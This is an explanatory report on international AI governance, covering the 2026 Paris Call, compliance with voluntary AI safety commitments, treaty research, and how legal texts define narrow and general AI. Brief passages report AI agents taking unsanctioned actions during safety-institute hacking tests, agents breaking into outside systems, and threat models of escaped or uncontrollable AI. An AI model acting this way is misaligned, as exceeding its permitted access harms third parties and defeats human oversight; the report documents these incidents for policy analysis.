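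The American delegation had come mainly to promote exports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented a programme to combine other countries' leading AI companies with American technology, finance foreign buyers through bodies such as the World Bank, and send technical volunteers abroad with the Peace Corps. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* explains that European and other Western governments had also grown less interested in new rules and hoped AI would revive their slow economies.

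This probably made the general wording of the New Delhi text easier for the United States to accept, because it could endorse trustworthy AI and continue selling American AI. Of the summit texts in the table, the United States and China both joined only those from Bletchley and New Delhi. Neither text gave them a specific task that they could clearly fail to perform.

### Severe risks return in 2026

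The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026. A week earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. SecurityWeek reported that Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger of such models but objected to the nationalist approach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders that countries needed an international forum to draw up safeguards and should not leave the task to technology companies.

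The American restriction made it harder to treat safety and access as separate subjects. France or Japan could lose access to a model because the US government considered it too dangerous for foreigners to use, and without shared tests they would have little basis for disputing that judgement.

The G7 leaders did not agree on a joint declaration about AI. Macron said several democracies would instead start building a platform for common standards, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*.

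On 21 September, the office of Finnish President Alexander Stubb published an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. It was joined by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of more than twenty countries, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They asked companies for more transparency, safety tests before deployment and independent evaluations. They also proposed exploring an international oversight mechanism that would set common standards and help countries share information about incidents.

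The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and France did not sign at the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that a missing signature did not necessarily mean opposition to the principle. France was not opposed, since Macron gathered signatures for a similar text of his own seven weeks later.

### Who signed the Paris Call

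Macron hosted a meeting of around fifty people on 9 November 2026, most of whom joined by video. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2025 Paris statement. In a post quoted by NDTV (2026), he said his reason was that AI was advancing very fast and posed "real risks to our collective security".

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed on the first day. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on a Canadian government statement, lists the ten companies that also signed that day: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations signed too, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio.

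*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the meeting, however. Germany and Spain had joined the September appeal but were not on the first list. No EU official appeared among the participants, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

The leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not among the first six signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan as an early endorser, but the other lists do not. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and planned to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, supported more cooperation on assessing risks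 but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports.

The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That description is generous, since sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul, though in a document of their own. In Paris, companies signed the same document as governments.

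### What the Paris Call's signatories promised

In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories start from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. They cite the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. They also cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably the Finnish-led appeal of September.

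Their first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing the risks. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, evaluators will concentrate on loss of control and malicious use, which covers cyberattacks and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The work will draw on an international network of government testing bodies that grew out of the Seoul agreement to connect safety institutes.

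Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. A standard format would make it easier to compare companies' models, since each developer can currently describe its tests in its own way. But the most worrying results, such as exactly how much a model helps someone make a nerve agent, are also the most likely to count as sensitive, so readers of the repository might see only the reassuring part of an evaluation.

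The second area of cooperation is incident alerts. Governments and companies promised to strengthen early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and cases in which people lose control of a system. If an AI agent at one company found a way out of its test environment, an alert could let other developers close the same gap before their own agents found it. The signatories agreed only to study whether early warning and reporting need a dedicated international mechanism. Governments also plan to provide confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

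Developers also promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models. They promised to strengthen internal oversight and establish ways to interrupt a model's operation.

How well a developer can keep that last promise depends on where the model runs. OpenAI can shut down a model that customers reach through its own service. When a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, other people run copies on their own machines, and the developer can't shut those copies down. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have released models this way, and Hugging Face hosts very many of them. For these models, an effective interruption mechanism would have to involve whoever runs each copy, or else developers would have to test more carefully before publishing.

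Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. For example, if an AI agent built in one country shut down hospitals in another, the victims would want to know whether they could claim compensation from the developer, the company that deployed the agent, or both. The stated aims are to protect those affected and to give companies legal certainty. Governments can pursue both, but the two aims may conflict. A low cap on damages would give companies a great deal of certainty but leave most victims of a catastrophe without full compensation.

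### Doubts and further signatures

Stanciuc notes that the signatories of the Paris Call did not agree on shared risk limits. In this respect the Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to set a risk limit and stop if it could not stay below it. Under the Call, signatories could all evaluate a model by the same method, publish the same alarming result and still release the model.

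The Élysée's communiqué on the meeting also gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would fail without regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards had failed before. The Canadian outlet BetaKit questioned how effective the commitments could be without the two countries that lead in AI.

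The last objection is strong but incomplete. The American government did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the Call covers several developers whose models cause the most concern. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers did not sign. A signatory that delays a model for independent tests may therefore lose customers to a company that did not sign.

Macron has proposed to remedy this by making acceptance of the Call's principles a condition of access to markets. He made the proposal in a video message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, in which he also said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. Google could then ignore the Call only by giving up its customers in the countries that imposed the condition. France could not easily impose it alone, because EU law governs most of the European AI market.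 The EU would have to adopt the condition, and its AI Act already imposes some of the same duties on companies that sell there.

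## Are non-binding promises on AI kept?

AI companies have usually kept promises to publish something, sometimes late. Outsiders can rarely tell whether companies have kept promises about how they develop their models, and one leading company has withdrawn a pledge before it became burdensome to keep. Governments set up the institutions they announced at the Bletchley and Seoul summits but didn't agree on the risk limits they had planned. Making a promise binding doesn't guarantee better results, because most kinds of treaty that researchers have studied did not measurably achieve their aims.

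### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The company promise made in Seoul in May 2024 is the easiest to check. Sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). Four more companies joined later.

In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, included frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories, though xAI's was still a draft. Of the other nine, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a document about AI that runs on its devices, and seven had published nothing. Nvidia later published a framework, bringing the total to twelve. Nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight signatories still had no framework,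 including all three Chinese ones (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI).

The count of twelve companies out of twenty overstates the promise's effect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, so at most nine frameworks can have resulted from the promise.

A published framework may also leave out much of what the company promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

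Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. They measure how much the documents promise against a demanding standard, not whether companies keep those promises. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so every company could have promised more by adopting practices from the others.

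Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If a framework says only that a developer "may consider" a pause, the developer can release any model without violating the framework.

Even where the wording is firm, outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several small lapses, including a round of tests it finished three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests.

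### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The commitments included testing models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights (a model's parameters) from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

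The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure matches the company scores it reports.

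A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, and only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. Some high scores are misleading too. The average for labelling audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because half of the companies made no models that produce such content, and many of those companies passed automatically.

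The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also did better than those that joined later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' business practices better. They did not score the companies' conduct before July 2023, so their results can't show how much the commitments changed that conduct.

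### Reporting on the Hiroshima code

The G7's code of conduct for developers also has a reporting system, which the OECD launched in February 2025. Thirteen companies promised at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025), and the first round was to close on 15 April. By the end of April, the OECD had published reports from eleven of them, and probably Google's too. It published Amazon's on 31 October.

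By the end of November 2026 the OECD's list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Organisations are supposed to update their reports every year, but Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which were among the original thirteen, had not filed a second one.

The overall increase is little guide to participation by the developers for whom the G7 wrote the code, because in June 2026 the OECD opened the system to organisations that only use or supply AI. The new participants include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The list has no reports from Meta, xAI, Mistral AI or any Chinese developer. The OECD doesn't verify the reports' contents, so a company can meet the system's requirements by describing itself favourably.

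### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable, but it dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but a long laboratory trial produced ambiguous results. It added that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might find some of the later safeguards impossible. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in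 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy keeps the safeguards already in place. It adds a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as non-binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of the company's models. It presents many of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

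In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund pointed out that the pledge had always been weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and preferred an open change to a promise it would not have kept. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse.

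Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied, so it did not exactly break its promise, and a study that counts broken promises would miss the change. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed, contain a similar promise. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that companies don't have to justify their safety decisions before any outside body. Nobody therefore has the authority to rule on whether the new policy is compatible with the Seoul promise.

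In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but Stelling and colleagues had also found commitments weakened, often without a clear justification.

### What governments did after Bletchley and Seoul

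Governments kept their promise to study the risks. They backed an international scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, and an interim version came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The latest full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was published in February 2026.

The network of AI safety institutes also took shape. Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests some of the most capable models. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that during the institute's tests of hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempted attack on a real software project. The institute contained the incident within about an hour and published a report on it.

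These institutions cost money but do not restrict any government or company. The Paris statement contained none of the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned in Seoul.

Researchers have studied the effect of a comparable non-binding promise in public health. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a voluntary code on the international recruitment of health workers, partly to protect countries that are short of them. Researchers asked people involved in the field in four high-income countries what had changed, first after eleven months and again after four years. Both times, most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*. These answers are opinions, not measurements of recruitment, but the respondents would probably have noticed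 a new policy.

### Whether treaties do better

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, and his colleagues published the broadest test of whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of these reported enough detail for their results to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

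Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. These results are for whole categories, so an individual environmental treaty could still have worked.

Hoffman and his colleagues also compared four features of treaties. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* explains that enforcement meant consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on such procedures.

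Another finding is more favourable to non-binding texts. The effects were strongest early on, much smaller after ratification, and absent after entry into force. Co-author Mathieu Poirier suggested in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the negotiations themselves may matter more than the law, because they bring officials together and attract publicity. Summits also do both. But the study looked at treaties, so it can't show how they compare with declarations that make the same promises.

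### Why compliance is weak evidence

States tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the states that join differ from the others before the treaty has had any effect.

Suppose forty countries join a treaty that bars companies from releasing very large AI models without an outside test, and after a year all forty are complying. If only two of them have companies that can train such models, the other thirty-eight complied without having to do anything. If those two already required the tests under their own laws, the treaty changed nothing despite full compliance.

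*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, reports that European countries quickly met their targets for protecting the ozone layer. Some researchers say this was because the countries' interests already agreed. Compromise was much harder over chloride pollution in rivers, where upstream and downstream countries wanted different things.

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Hoffman and his colleagues found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, but this doesn't prove that the convention caused it. A government might join because it has a serious problem or wants to deflect criticism, and nearly every country has joined this convention, leaving hardly any non-members for comparison.

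The result on enforcement has the same weakness. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, in which case the sanctions would not be causing the good compliance. Similarly, Poirier noted that treaties among small groups of states seemed to work better, perhaps because those states were already like-minded.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing changes in conduct between states that join a treaty and similar states that don't. But if a new government both joins a treaty and reforms its laws, researchers using this method may still credit the treaty with reforms the government would have made anyway. Most of the studies of AI companies lack such a comparison.

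### Speed, membership and cost

One argument for non-binding texts, often called soft law, is that they can be agreed quickly. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* praises the WHO's tobacco treaty but acknowledges that treaties take a long time to negotiate, that most of their benefits come far in the future, and that the talks may fail altogether. The Seoul commitments came six months after the first AI summit. Both American and Chinese companies made them, which the law firm Freshfields considered particularly significant in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* because the two countries regulate technology so differently.

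Non-binding promises can also become binding. Anthropic's 2023 policy inspired similar ones at other companies, the Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks, and lawmakers then wrote them into law. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give regulators a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. New York has passed a similar law. This took about two years, much less than most treaties take, but it happened in individual jurisdictions and produced no binding rule between countries.

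California's approach also has a weakness, because the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. Anthropic now keeps a separate document to meet its legal duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy more freely.

Critics reply that soft law fails when keeping a promise puts a company at a disadvantage. If one developer delays a dangerous model while its competitors do not, it loses customers and the public may face the same dangers anyway. A binding rule can solve this problem by holding every company it covers to the same requirement. The argument fits Anthropic's explanation of its retreat, and Bengio had said in Seoul that the companies' commitments would eventually need to be backed by regulation. David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety team, made the same objection to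 the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, calling it "no substitute for hard law" in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

Companies sometimes make sacrifices voluntarily. Wright notes that OpenAI paused a model in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, though its agents had recently broken into outside systems and it had strong reasons of its own to stop. Binding law does not always last either. President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, while the voluntary commitments of 2023 formally remained in place.

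Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that most AI rules, voluntary or mandatory, were too new to show which approach works better. The EU may soon provide a more direct comparison. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the European Commission's AI Office formally asked leading developers for details of their security practices, according to Wright. Under the White House commitments, companies had disclosed very little about one of these practices, the protection of model weights. A company that told the public nothing then risked only a low score, but it can now be fined for refusing to answer the Commission. Even if security improves, it will be hard to tell how much the law contributed, because that summer's break-ins also gave every developer a reason to tighten it.

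## Do these texts distinguish narrow AI from general AI?

Most of these texts do not distinguish narrow AI from general AI, and none has a category for AGI. The UN's civilian resolutions and the Council of Europe's convention use the same terms for a spam filter and a frontier model. Some summit texts deal specifically with frontier AI but define it loosely. The EU AI Act is the only binding law shared by several countries that puts general-purpose models in a separate category, and it uses a training-compute threshold to single out the most heavily trained ones.

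The United States has added a complication. By an executive order of September 2026, its government now calls all AI "super intelligence".

| Text | Term | Covers a spam filter? | Singles out the most capable general models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | AI system | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention | AI system | Yes | No |
| UN resolution 78/265 | AI system, undefined | Probably | No, apart from two passing mentions |
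| Hiroshima code of conduct | Most advanced AI systems | No | Yes, without a threshold |
| Bletchley Declaration | Frontier AI | No | Yes, together with some narrow systems |
| Seoul company commitments | Frontier AI | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, rules on models | General-purpose AI model | No | Yes, with a compute threshold |
| US executive order of 2026 | Super intelligence | Yes | No |

The Geneva text on autonomous weapons doesn't fit the table, because it describes what a weapon does and never mentions AI.

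### A definition that covers a spam filter

The most widely used definition of an AI system comes from the OECD. The version its members adopted in November 2023 describes a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The Council of Europe's convention uses this definition almost word for word, and the EU's AI Act uses a close variant.

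A spam filter meets every part of the definition. Its objective is to keep junk out of the inbox, and its input is an email. It infers from patterns in earlier emails whether the new one is junk, and this prediction changes what the user sees. GPT-6 Astra meets the same conditions, with a prompt as its input and text or computer code as its output. A spreadsheet that adds up a column does not meet the definition, because it applies a rule that a person wrote and infers nothing.

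The OECD adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The drafters could have separated the spam filter from Astra by setting a threshold on either scale, but they did not.

Covering both narrow and general AI suits a human rights treaty. If a program wrongly stops a woman's benefits, the harm to her is the same whether the program is a simple scoring tool or a general system. But duties that apply to both kinds of system can't be very specific about either. The Council of Europe's convention calls for governments to consider how severe and likely a harm is, which would allow stricter measures for a frontier model, though each government decides whether to adopt them.

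UN General Assembly Resolution 78/265 does not define AI. It specifies only which AI systems count as "safe, secure and trustworthy", by listing qualities such as reliability and respect for human rights. The draft resolution mentions "large language models" once, in a paragraph on linguistic and cultural diversity, and "advanced" AI systems once, in a paragraph on sharing information about good practice. It sets no separate safeguards for either, and it does not use the terms "AGI", "general-purpose", "frontier" or "superintelligence". According to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted that draft, so the resolution distinguishes narrow from general AI no more firmly than the draft did.

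### Frontier AI at Bletchley and Seoul

The G7's Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, both from 2023, concentrate on the most capable systems. The code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", such as foundation models and generative AI, but it doesn't explain how advanced a system has to be.

The Bletchley Declaration comes closer to a definition. It describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" with capabilities that could cause harm. A program that only designs proteins might therefore count as frontier AI if its designs could help someone make a toxin. The declaration is unusual in using the word "narrow", and it does so to group some narrow systems with general ones.

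The word "today's" could refer to November 2023 or to whenever the declaration is read. If it refers to November 2023, the standard is roughly GPT-4, and many small models that anyone can download now exceed it. If the standard moves, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does, even though it is just as dangerous. The ambiguity matters little in a declaration that nobody has to apply, but under a treaty a government would need to know which models it had to regulate.

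The companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 defined frontier AI much as the Bletchley Declaration had, but dropped the word "today's" and the clause on narrow AI. Their standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and the commitments cover only general models. A company that signed them would have promised nothing about a narrow AI program for work on proteins.

### The EU's two classes of model

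Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 give a more practical test. A model normally counts if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess model that took 10²⁴ operations would not count, because it can only play chess.

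General-purpose models with systemic risk form a smaller class with stricter duties. The legal criterion is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators would find that hard to judge while a model is still in training, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

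By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs this many operations:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above it. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

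| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

All four models would normally count as general-purpose under the Commission's test, including the smallest, which could run on a phone. The EU's threshold for generality is therefore far below anything researchers would call AGI.

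The third model in the table is the same size as the second but exceeds the threshold because its developer used more data. A large model can also fall below the threshold, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of 2024 had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above it.

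A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, autonomy and the number of business users. It can change the threshold as training methods improve.

The systemic-risk rules do not apply to narrow models, however much compute their developers use. Even if the protein program took 10²⁶ operations to train, it would fall outside both classes, although other parts of the Act might cover particular uses of it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump repealed, treated such systems more strictly. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it set the threshold at 10²³, a thousand times lower. The drafters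 assumed that a narrow model could be dangerous at a much smaller scale.

### How AI became "super intelligence" in Washington

In September 2026 President Trump held an online poll on renaming AI "Superior", "Extreme" or "Supreme" Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence*. He complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He chose none of the three names, and on 22 September told the UN General Assembly that his government would use "super intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

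A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. The order's first section praises the capabilities of "today's frontier systems", but section 3 gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law.

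That broad meaning covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal analysis on Mondaq that quotes this definition, concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. A spam filter on a government computer now officially counts as super intelligence, so the name does not indicate how capable a system is.

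The statutory wording closely follows the OECD's original 2019 definition. The OECD has since removed "human-defined", partly because a system can learn objectives that nobody wrote down. The older wording fits the new name poorly, because many people who worry about superintelligence in the usual sense fear a machine that pursues goals nobody gave it.

The term could acquire a narrower legal meaning. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflected the capabilities praised in the order's first section. Congress would have to pass the definition into law, and it would apply only in the United States.

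Meanwhile, members of Congress were using "superintelligence" in its older sense. The day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on it, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as targeting one type of AI. Under the executive order's definition of "super intelligence", such a ban would cover all AI.

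### Two names for one dialogue

The difference in vocabulary immediately appeared in diplomacy. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese and U.S. statements, which are nearly identical. Xinhua, the state news agency, also wrote only of artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026).

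The United States and China agreed to talk about AI in general, although a reader who knew only the American account might think the talks were about machines that surpass humanity. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Either government could report an escaped frontier agent or a faulty traffic-control program, and neither country's account excludes the traffic-control fault.

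If the dialogue led to a treaty, the two names could cause a legal dispute. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters presume that a term means the same in each official language version, and they give it a special meaning if the parties intended one. They would probably conclude that both versions meant AI. But if the parties wanted to restrict only machines far beyond human ability, they would have to say so in a definitions clause, because the American name no longer has that meaning.

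Russia objected to the name in October. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov complained that Washington was replacing "generally accepted and clear terminology", according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He also called the change a departure from keeping humans in control and linked it to an American strategy of technological dominance. The order contains nothing on human control, so that part of his complaint is weak. His point about terminology is better, although the old term is less clear than he claims, since UNESCO's members chose not to define it.

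Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". But his order on the name does not bind private companies, as The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) notes, and it cannot bind other governments.

### The case for a separate AGI category

Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, has campaigned for the UN to address AGI separately. His slide deck *AGI Governance and the United Nations* lists the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 and argues that the General Assembly must deal with AGI next. An expert panel on AGI that he chaired for a council of former General Assembly presidents recommended, among other things, a framework convention on AGI.

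The main argument for a separate category is that some mistakes with AGI might be irreversible. A city that finds its fraud-detection software unfair can stop using it. Glenn's panel warned that more autonomous systems that can improve themselves and are connected to infrastructure could become uncontrollable, and that people might then be unable to restore reliable oversight. Rules that rely on finding and correcting faults after release would be inadequate for such a system.

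A general system can also do things that fall under different regulators. The dangers the panel listed included weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and banks, and an extreme concentration of power. Separate rules on medicine, finance and weapons would each cover only part of what one system could do, and nobody would be responsible for the whole system.

Glenn's other evidence is that bodies with a broad mandate neglect AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the former Assembly presidents, reports remarks by Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and is a member of Glenn's own. Bengio reportedly said that the UN panel "unfortunately" had no working group on AGI. One group dealt with misalignment, where an AI system's aims differ from what people intended, and with related security and safety issues. But most members worried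 much more about current harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. Resistance to "more hypothetical" risks came from ordinary academics as well as from members with links to industry. Bengio expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow.

This second-hand account dates from May 2026, before the UN panel released its first report. Control was one of the main themes when the co-chairs presented that report in July, so the panel evidently did not drop the subject. But every member had to approve the report, so a topic that most of them considered hypothetical could still have received less space than a separate working group would have given it.

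### Objections to the category

Critics can first object that AGI has no agreed definition, a difficulty illustrated by Glenn's own slides, which divide it into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and he acknowledges that some people think it already exists. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly, which he thinks could happen in two to five years. Later AGI is a transition to superintelligence beyond human control.

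Early AGI is defined by how its performance compares with people's, mid AGI by one particular ability, and later AGI by its outcome. A treaty that applied from the first stage might cover chatbots already on sale, while one that applied only once a system was beyond human control would come too late.

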